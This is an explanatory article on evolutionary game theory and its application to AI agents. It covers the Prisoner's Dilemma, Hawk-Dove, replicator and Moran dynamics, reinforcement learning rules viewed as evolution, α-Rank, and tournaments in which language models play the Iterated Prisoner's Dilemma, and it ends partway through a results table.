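# Evolutionary Game Theory, AI Agents and Games Between Humans and AI

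## Evolutionary game theory in brief

Evolutionary game theory studies how the shares of strategies in a population change when its members more often copy strategies with higher payoffs. It began in biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals that fight over food or mates so often hold back from serious injury. They answered by treating the payoff of a contest as reproductive success, so that animals with a more successful way of fighting leave more offspring that fight the same way. Economists and other social scientists later adopted the method, since the mathematics does not require genes. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) gives the same equations both a genetic interpretation, in which successful types reproduce faster, and a cultural one, in which individuals imitate whoever is doing better. Neither interpretation requires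 anyone to work out the best move, whereas classical game theory assumes players who reason perfectly and know that their opponents do too.

Evolutionary game theory has a new application in AI systems, because developers keep the versions of a model that perform well and retire the others, and users move to whichever assistant or prompt seems to be working for other people. One question is which AI behaviours remain when people copy the successful ones and drop the failures. Another is whether the answer is any guide to how AI deals with people, which is harder because people are also players and their behaviour changes too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how the behaviour of AI systems affects how well humans do, and how human responses affect which AI systems get reproduced. Studies of either question use the same few tools, most of which need only arithmetic.

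### Games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. In a one-round game it is just a move, but in a repeated game it must cover every possible history of play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that such an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

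Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A game like this, in which the best choice for each individual leaves the group worse off, is called a social dilemma.

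In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore usually let the game end at random. After each round, it continues with probability δ, the continuation probability, and ends with probability 1 − δ, the termination probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average.

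### When cooperation can last

Grim Trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Two Grim Trigger players earn 3 in every round, which comes to 3/(1 − δ) over an average game. A player who defects against Grim Trigger from the start gets 5 once and then 1 per round for as long as the game lasts, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when

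3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change this threshold, because the game has the same expected future at every round. If the game lasts fewer than two rounds on average, the immediate gain from defecting is larger than the expected later losses.

Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a player who always defects, it behaves like Grim Trigger, so deterring constant defection again requires δ to be at least 1/2. Unlike Grim Trigger, Tit for Tat resumes cooperating after the other player does, so a player can cheat with less punishment by alternating between defection and cooperation. The alternating player receives 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. Compared with steady cooperation, that is 2 more in one round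 and 3 less in the next, and the next round occurs only with probability δ. Alternating gains nothing when 2 ≤ 3δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Between the two thresholds, Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation but Tit for Tat cannot, because Tit for Tat forgives. Suppose δ is 0.6, which makes the average game two and a half rounds long. Against either strategy, steady cooperation earns an average of 7.5 points and constant defection earns 6.5. But alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 7.8 against Tit for Tat, more than steady cooperation does. Both thresholds determine only whether cooperation can survive once it exists. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ.

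Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. One accidental defection between two Grim Trigger players ends their cooperation for good. Two Tit for Tat players instead take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and average 2.5 a round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern. Two players using Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, return to cooperation. The strategy repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or a 0. The player who defected by accident has earned 5 and defects again, while the other has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that the strategy was unexpectedly successful in simulated evolution. They attributed this to its ability to correct mistakes and to exploit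 unconditional cooperators, against whom it keeps defecting after an accidental defection earns it 5.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift is vulnerable to players who always defect. Against such a player, Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates every other round, so the defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players earn from each other. Because the 5 comes first, any chance of the game ending gives the defector a higher expected payoff. The strategy is therefore never fully safe with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, though it can be with others.

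### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for Tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted computer programs for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a random player. The program with the highest average score won. Tit for Tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63, even though entrants to the second had seen the results of the first. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, does not try to outscore its partner, and is simple enough for others to understand.

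It is unclear how far that conclusion generalizes. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the second tournament running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which originally came third, won 31%, so a different program could have won the original tournament by chance. The field also suited Tit for Tat. Many entrants had designed their programs to resemble it or to work well with it, and players cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65%, Borufsen's program finished tenth and Tit for Tat finished below it. In a field of 272 strategies, no original entry made the top fifteen, and researchers had tuned most of the leading strategies by automated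 search. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and likewise found that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoff values.

A tournament of this kind keeps the set of strategies fixed, so a strategy can earn much of its score against weak opponents that would soon disappear if players copied successful strategies. In evolutionary models, the mix of strategies changes as players copy the successful ones.

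### Evolutionarily stable strategies

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, a rare alternative cannot displace. Maynard Smith and Price gave two conditions, either of which is sufficient. The first is that the common strategy earns more against itself than the rare one earns against it. The second is that these payoffs are equal, but the common strategy earns more against the rare one than the rare one earns against itself. The second condition covers alternatives that do no worse at first and lose out only once there are enough of them to meet each other. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defection meets the first condition because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0, while defectors get 1 against each other.

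Maynard Smith and Price used a contest called Hawk-Dove, in which two animals want the same prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove retreats if the other attacks. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4, two Hawks who meet each have an even chance of either result, for an average of −1. Two Doves share the prize.

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
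| a Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable. A lone Hawk gets 2 in a population of Doves, who get 1 each, and a lone Dove gets 0 in a population of Hawks, who get −1 each. If a share *h* of the population plays Hawk and everyone meets at random, a Hawk earns −*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 − 3*h*, on average, and a Dove earns 1 − *h*. The two are equal when *h* is one half, which is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury. Hawks earn more and spread when *h* is below one half, and Doves do when it is above.

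A single strategy can achieve the same balance by playing Hawk half the time, and that mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable. Hawk and Dove both earn 0.5 against it, as it does against itself, so its stability depends on Maynard Smith and Price's second condition. It meets that condition because it earns −0.5 against a Hawk, where a Hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a Dove, where a Dove would earn 1.

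This point is stable only in the sense that it resists invasion. Its average payoff is 0.5, half of what a population of Doves would get. The calculation assumes a single population in which anyone can meet anyone and play either Hawk or Dove. If the two players in each contest come from separate populations, the same payoffs push one population towards all Hawk and the other towards all Dove.

### The replicator equation

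Stability analysis identifies resting places but is silent on how a population gets there. The standard model of the path is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, πᵢ is the strategy's fitness, meaning the payoff that determines how often others copy it, and π̄ is the average fitness of the population.

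In a Hawk-Dove population that starts with 20% Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and a Dove earns 0.8. The average payoff is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the Hawk share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096. After one unit of time, calculated as a single step, the share is 29.6%. Repeating the calculation gives 38.1%. Growth slows as the two payoffs converge, and it stops when Hawks make up half the population.

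Traulsen and Hauert sort games with two strategies by which strategy does better when rare. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defection does better however common it is, so it takes over (dominance). In Hawk-Dove, each strategy does better when rare, so the population settles on a mixture (coexistence). The only other pattern, apart from exact ties, is that each strategy does better when common, so the outcome depends on the starting mix.

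The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma can produce that last pattern, for example when Tit for Tat competes with Always Defect in games of ten rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, 14 in all, and Tit for Tat gets 9. If a share *x* of the population plays Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat earns 9 + 21*x* on average and Always Defect earns 10 + 4*x*. These are equal at *x* = 1/17, or about 6%. Tit for Tat dies out if it starts below that share and takes over if it starts above it. A fairly small group of reciprocators can therefore take over a population of defectors, though a single one in a large population cannot.

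The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population, random meetings and no new strategies, so a strategy that dies out never returns. Dropping one of these assumptions can change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May in which players on a grid meet only their neighbours in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 2.8, against 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defection took over, as it does under the replicator equation. When the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely.

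### Small populations and luck

Real groups are finite, and chance matters in them. The Moran process is the usual model of such groups. At each step, it picks one member to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and replaces a randomly picked member with the copy.

Fitness here is a weight in a lottery, so it must be positive, but payoffs can be negative, as when two Hawks get −1 each. The usual fix is to add a baseline, so that fitness is 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, where the selection strength *w* sets how strongly payoff differences affect who gets copied. At *w* = 0, everyone has fitness 1 and payoffs are irrelevant. In a population of two Hawks and three Doves where each animal meets every other, a Hawk meets one Hawk and three Doves and averages 1.25, while a Dove meets two of each and averages 0.5. If *w* is 0.2, a Hawk's fitness is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 and a Dove's is 0.8 + 0.1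 = 0.9. The chance that the next copy is a Hawk is then 2.1/4.8, or about 44%, slightly above the Hawks' 40% share of the population. The number of Hawks rises only if the copy also replaces a Dove, which happens three times in five, so it rises with probability 0.26. It falls with probability 0.225, nearly as often despite the Hawks' higher fitness, and stays the same about half the time.

Without new strategies, a process like this ends in fixation, when the whole population uses one strategy. A neutral strategy, which earns exactly what the others earn, reaches fixation with probability equal to its starting share. This is because everyone eventually descends from a single member of the original population, and if all have equal fitness, each of the *N* members has a 1/*N* chance of being that ancestor. A strategy that starts with *i* users therefore has an *i*/*N* chance of fixation.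 Traulsen and Hauert derive the same result algebraically. When a strategy is as likely to gain a user as to lose one, each additional starting user raises its chance of fixation by the same amount. That chance goes from 0 with no users to 1 with *N*, so the amount must be 1/*N*.

In a population of 20, a single neutral newcomer has a 5% chance of taking over, so selection favours a newcomer only if its chance is higher than that. A constant 10% advantage in fitness raises the chance to about 11%, so even a clearly superior strategy usually disappears when it starts from one copy.

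Fermi imitation suits social learning better, because nobody has to die or be replaced. One player looks at another and copies the other's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The rule takes its name from a formula in physics, and β is again the selection strength, here with no upper limit. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) adopted the rule because changing β alone can take it from pure chance to strict imitation of the player with the higher payoff. Suppose the other player earns 3 and the observer earns 1. The observer copies with probability 0.88 when β = 1. With β = 0.1 the probability is 0.55, barely above chance, and with β = 10 copying is almost certain. The rule also allows errors. At β = 1, the player who earns 3 will copy the one who earns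 1 about 12% of the time.

Luck of this sort can undo cooperation that looks secure. In a population of only Tit for Tat players, someone who always cooperates earns the same as everyone else, so the number of unconditional cooperators drifts at random. In the ten-round games above, a defector earns 14 against Tit for Tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed roughly 44% of the population, a lone defector earns more than the 30 that everyone else gets, and defection spreads. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes this cycle in simulated populations of 20.

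García and Traulsen note that the researcher normally picks by hand which strategies are in the game, and that this choice affects the result. A population limited to Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect shows more cooperation than one that contains every strategy conditioned on the opponent's last move, because the short list leaves out some of the ways cooperation breaks down. This is relevant to AI because the strategies a learning algorithm finds or a language model writes may not be the ones a theorist would have listed.

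### What reproduction can mean for software

Selection requires variation, heredity and differences in how far variants spread. Software can meet these conditions in several ways, though how much selection AI systems undergo in practice is disputed.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as an organism that reproduces through retraining, whether by fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on an old one's outputs) or the training of the next generation. It treats the adjustments within a single training run as the organism's development, and selection as happening between finished models.

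Reproduction can also be a developer's decision to keep one version and abandon another. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will control this process at first, since they decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. Fitness then means whatever those people reward, which may or may not resemble the payoff in a particular game. The unit being copied can also be much smaller than a model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents sustain themselves by answering arithmetic problems, and new agents start with altered copies of successful agents' system prompts (their standing instructions).

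Each of these mechanisms may pass on more than a fixed strategy. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, distinguish Darwinian evolution, in which individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, from Lamarckian evolution, in which they also learn and pass on what they have learned. The basic replicator and Moran models are Darwinian in this sense. The difference mainly affects speed. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, but with inherited learning the time no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start.

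Finally, a user can switch to what worked for someone else, without any change to a model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who compare results in pairs and copy by Fermi imitation with a selection strength of 1. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so even the widest possible gap leads to copying only 73% of the time. Users copy the choice of model and a general attitude, selfish or collective, but not the assistant's strategy, because they typically cannot see it.

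## Learning algorithms described as evolution

Something like selection can also happen inside a single learner. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, and many such algorithms keep a probability for each possible action. These probabilities add up to one, like the shares of strategies in a population, and they rise for actions that bring high rewards. Researchers have proved that the behaviour of some algorithms follows, on average, the replicator equation or a close variant of it. The "population" here is the set of actions available to one agent. No AI system copies another, so the theorems describe how an agent learns and don't cover how people choose among finished agents. Most of this mathematics dates from 1997 to 2019, before language models became the usual kind of AI agent.

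### Cross learning

Cross learning takes its name from John Cross, who proposed it in 1973. After each round, the agent raises the probability of the action it just took, by an amount proportional to the reward, and lowers the other probabilities to match. If the agent takes action *j* and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1, then

xⱼ rises by αr(1 − xⱼ), and every other xᵢ falls by αrxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the probability of action *i* and α is the size of the learning step.

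The Prisoner's Dilemma can be used here once its payoffs are divided by 5, which makes them 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If both players cooperate half the time, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6. When the agent cooperates, its probability of cooperating rises by 0.3 × 0.5α = 0.15α on average. When it defects, that probability falls by 0.6 × 0.5α = 0.3α on average. Each happens half the time, so the expected change is −0.075α. Cooperating never lowers the probability of cooperating again, so cooperation declines only because defection is reinforced more strongly.

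The same sum works for any game. Action *i* gains αxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)πᵢ from the rounds in which the agent takes it, where πᵢ is its expected reward, and loses αxᵢxⱼπⱼ to each other action *j*. Adding these up gives

expected change in xᵢ = αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where π̄ is the agent's average reward. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares.

This describes only the average, and real play is random. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation as its steps shrink. With small steps, an agent plays many rounds before its probabilities change much, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step of 0.001. The learners' paths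 followed the equation closely in all three games tested, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each learner has its own set of probabilities, so two learners correspond to two separate populations. In Hawk-Dove, one learner therefore tends to end up playing Hawk and the other Dove.

The theorem also guarantees convergence only over a fixed, finite period (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). If the step size α stays fixed and learning continues indefinitely, an early run of luck can become permanent, because an action whose probability reaches zero is never chosen again. Ianni (2011) points out that Cross learners may therefore fail to learn even an equilibrium in which switching to any other action gives a strictly lower payoff. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium. With α = 1, two agents that each start with a 50% probability of cooperating have about a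 12% chance of both cooperating in every round, since each round of mutual cooperation raises that probability, from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.92, then 0.968. With α = 0.1, the chance is about one in 300 million. The replicator equation predicts defection in both cases, but the prediction is much more reliable when α = 0.1.

### Q-learning and exploration

Q-learning, a more widely used method, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In a one-round game, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. It also needs a rule for choosing actions, such as Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated reward and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at a high one it chooses almost at random. For two actions,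 this formula is the same as the one for Fermi imitation, with 1/τ as the selection strength.

Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived the corresponding equation in 2003. Bloembergen and colleagues give it as

dxᵢ/dt = (αxᵢ/τ)(πᵢ − π̄) − αxᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ).

The first term is selection, as in the replicator equation. The second is exploration, which pushes probabilities towards equality and so acts like mutation in a biological population.

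In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, let *x* be one player's probability of cooperating and *y* the other's. Defecting pays 5*y* + (1 − *y*) and cooperating pays 3*y*, so defecting pays 1 + *y* more. The equation then becomes

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[ln((1 − x)/x) − (1 + y)/τ].

Learning comes to rest when the two terms in the square brackets are equal. If both players use the same temperature, they rest at the same probability:

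| Temperature τ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 34% | 1.90 |
| no limit | 50% | 2.25 |

Exploration moves the resting point away from pure defection, so both players earn more. But they haven't learned to cooperate in any useful sense, because each cooperates at the same rate whatever the other does, and either would gain by lowering its own temperature. A population of AI agents that cooperates 23% of the time could therefore be doing so only because of random exploration.

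The equation assumes that the agent updates all its estimates at once, while ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it took. In 2010 Michael Kaisers and Tuyls proposed a frequency-adjusted version that compensates by taking larger steps for rarely used actions. The equation is exact for this version in the limit of small steps, but Garrido-Merchán notes that it is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning.

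### Which algorithms have such a description

Bloembergen and colleagues compared six learning rules in two-player, two-action games. In the table below, *x* is the probability of the first action, and *g* is the first action's payoff minus the second's, given the opponent's current behaviour. The last column is for Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

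| Learning rule | Rate of change of *x* | In Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | α*g* | cycles |
| Win or Learn Fast | α*g*, with a larger α when doing badly | converges |
| Weighted policy learning | α*g*(1 − *x*) if *g* is positive, α*gx* if negative | converges |
| Cross learning | α*x*(1 − *x*)*g* | cycles |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | α*x*(1 − *x*)[*g*/τ − ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))] | spirals in |
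| Regret minimisation | α*x*(1 − *x*)*g*, divided by a number near 1 | cycles |

Every rule responds to *g*, the payoff difference, but only the last three include the factor *x*(1 − *x*), which makes a learning process resemble a population. A strategy with few users gives others few examples to copy, so it spreads slowly at first even if its payoff is high. Plain gradient ascent doesn't have this delay. Therefore, only some algorithms that learn from rewards resemble evolution.

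Even an exact description may not yield a stable prediction. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the replicator equation keeps the product of the three probabilities constant, so a learner's behaviour circles the equilibrium forever. Its average reward stays at zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would conclude that learning had finished. Garrido-Merchán also simulated multiplicative weights, a method that approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink. With a step size of 0.1, the learner drifted away from the equilibrium, and after 2,000 steps one player's probability of choosing Rock had fallen from 40% to about 14%. In some simple games the dynamics are chaotic.

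### Learners in social dilemmas

The theory predicts that independent learners end up defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) reports the same result for an infinitely large population of Cross learners.

Learners may fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts a hare always gets 3, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets 1. Garrido-Merchán calculated how often players make each choice when they take turns revising their choices by the Boltzmann formula. At a temperature of 0.5, both hunt hares 85% of the time and both hunt stags 12% of the time. Hunting hares is the safer choice if the partner sometimes errs, and more training does not change that. One remedy is leniency, in which a learner collects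 several rewards for an action and counts only the best. Bloembergen and colleagues showed that lenient learners move more readily towards hunting stags, and that a lenient learner can lead an ordinary one to do the same.

All of these games have a payoff matrix fixed in advance. In richer environments, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many moves, and the payoffs are unknown until agents have learned to play. Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied two such video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. In both games, the environment's settings affected how cooperatively the agents learned to behave.

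Leibo and colleagues then derived a payoff matrix from the learned behaviour. For Wolfpack, they treated behaviour learned under a large radius or group bonus as cooperation, and behaviour learned under a small radius or bonus as defection. They paired the trained wolves to get a payoff for each combination. Depending on the settings, the resulting matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Evolutionary game theory can analyse such a matrix, but only after training has produced it, and changing the environment can change which game the matrix represents.

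More recent work includes the changing environment in the equations. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses learners whose actions affect both their immediate payoffs and the state of the game, and finds that exploration makes learning more stable and increases cooperation.

### How learners reach reciprocity

A learner that can only choose between cooperating and defecting cannot reciprocate. If it can remember earlier rounds, it can use reciprocal strategies such as Tit for Tat. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proved that replicator-type learners with enough memory, if they can see each other's moves accurately, can come close to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes include full cooperation and many worse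 results, and which one the learners reach depends partly on their starting strategies.

Opponent-aware learning tries to steer towards the better outcomes. An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, known as LOLA, that takes the other player's next learning step into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine the two policies, and V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, the first agent maximises

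V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)),

where Δθ₂ is the step the opponent would take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, because what the opponent finds profitable depends on how the first agent behaves. An agent that always defects teaches its opponent to defect. One that returns cooperation for cooperation teaches it to cooperate, and LOLA counts that influence as part of the value of reciprocating.

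Foerster and colleagues used a version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents learned something close to Tit for Tat. Self-interested learning can therefore lead to reciprocity without any reward for being nice. However, these agents stored their strategy as a short table of probabilities, and LOLA must know or estimate the opponent's policy and assume that the opponent learns in a particular way. Garrido-Merchán lists no general guarantee of convergence for methods of this kind.

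### Ranking agents with α-Rank

Evolutionary models can also compare agents that have finished learning. Ranking systems usually give each player a single rating, such as the Elo rating in chess, but this fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead ranks agents by how much time an imaginary evolving population would spend using each one.

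The method starts with a table of results, for example the rate at which each version of a Go program beats each other version. It then imagines a population in which everyone uses the same agent, until one member switches to another agent at random. Members copy each other by Fermi imitation until the newcomer has either taken over or died out, and only then does another newcomer appear. In a population of *m* members, the newcomer's chance of fixation is

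(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is its payoff advantage and α is now the selection strength. These chances determine how often the population moves from one agent to another, and hence the share of time it spends with each.

With *m* = 50 and α = 0.1, a single Paper player in a population of Rock players has an 18% chance of taking over, compared with 2% for a neutral newcomer. A single Rock player among Paper players has a chance of about 0.001%. The population keeps moving from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, and spends a third of its time at each, so the three rank equally. If one agent beats all the others and selection is strong, the population consists of that agent almost all the time. For games with different roles, such as buyer and seller, the method uses one population per role.

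The scores depend on the selection strength, α, and at α = 0 all agents score equally whatever their results. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. Adding or removing an agent can also change the other agents' scores. They applied the method to versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, simulated soccer players and poker programs. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses it to rank combinations of policies in games that change over time. The evolution in α-Rank is a way to calculate a ranking and is not evidence that real users would switch between agents this way.

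### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The theorems on Cross learning and Q-learning assume that an agent keeps a separate number for each action. Modern agents use neural networks, and a common way to train them is softmax policy gradient. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then raises the scores of actions that do better than average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that in the simplest setting, with one decision and full knowledge of the payoffs, the score of action *i* changes by

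αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

Under the replicator equation, the score would change by α(πᵢ − π̄). Policy gradient multiplies this change by xᵢ, the action's probability, so it is slow to return to actions it now rarely takes. If an action with a probability of 1% becomes the best one, its score rises at a hundredth of the speed it would under the replicator equation.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Matching Pennies with a third action that always loses. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The policy gradient learner adapted so slowly after the switch that its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight grew in proportion to the length of the game. For a learner equivalent to the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant as the game got longer.

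Their solution, Neural Replicator Dynamics, removes the extra factor by changing one line of the training algorithm. They tested it with small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and reversed the rewards at intervals during training. In all three games, the new method converged faster than policy gradient and finished closer to equilibrium. Morrill (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that the method's updates are noisier than those of policy gradient when an agent sees the reward only for the action it tried, which is the normal situation outside small games. The extra noise comes from correcting for how rarely the agent tries each action.

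None of these theorems covers a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model chooses each word or word fragment from tens of thousands of options, and the same weights produce all its answers, so a reward for one answer also changes the probability of others. Developers commonly train language models with forms of policy gradient. Even in an idealised case with one prompt and a short list of possible answers, basic policy gradient has the extra factor that Hennes and colleagues identified, so it departs from the replicator equation. The equation might still roughly predict whether a model learns to cooperate or defect, but researchers would have to compare its predictions with actual training runs to establish that.

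## Tournaments in which language models choose each move

No theorem predicts how a trained language model will play a repeated game, so researchers have measured it. In the studies below, a model receives the history of the match each round and chooses its next move, instead of writing a complete strategy as code before play begins. The model never changes, and in studies with selection, only the number of copies of it in the population does.

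### Payne and Alloui-Cros's seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against classic strategies and made extra copies of the agents that scored well. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase every agent played every other, which makes 276 matches for 24 agents.

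The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, and no match went past 30 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models the payoffs, that probability and the history of the match, and told them to maximise their total score. The models had to write a short explanation and then a single letter, C or D. They made 31,949 decisions over the seven tournaments.

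A strategy's fitness was its average score per move. Between phases, the number of copies changed according to

new copies = old copies × (F/F̄)²,

where F is the strategy's fitness and F̄ is the average fitness of the strategies still present, counting each strategy once however many copies it has. Squaring makes selection stronger. Payne and Alloui-Cros then rounded each result to the nearest whole number, so any strategy below 0.5 died out. If the total came out too high, they removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, and if it came out too low, they added copies of the highest-scoring one.

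Suppose the average fitness is 2.5 and every strategy has two copies. A strategy that scores 2.9 has a relative fitness of 1.16, so it gets 2 × 1.16² = 2.69 copies, which rounds to three. A strategy that scores 2.1 gets 2 × 0.84² = 1.41, which rounds to one. A strategy that scores 2.7 is above average, but it gets 2 × 1.08² = 2.33, which rounds to two, so its number of copies doesn't change.

### What happened as games got shorter

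Cooperating with an opponent that plays Grim Trigger is worthwhile when the continuation probability is at least 1/2, and with one that plays Tit for Tat when it is at least 2/3. Termination probabilities of 10% and 25% give continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, which meet both thresholds, while a termination probability of 75% gives 0.25, which meets neither. Against Grim Trigger, constant cooperation earns an average of 30, 12 and 4 points in the three conditions, and constant defection earns 14, 8 and 5.33.

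The table gives each model's cooperation rate and its number of copies in the fifth phase. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Models | Termination probability | Google | OpenAI | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63%, 2 copies | 81%, 2 copies | Win-Stay Lose-Shift (6), Grim Trigger (5) |
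| Older | 25% | 47%, 2 copies | 80%, 2 copies | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 85%, 2 copies | 88%, 3 copies | Bayesian (7) |
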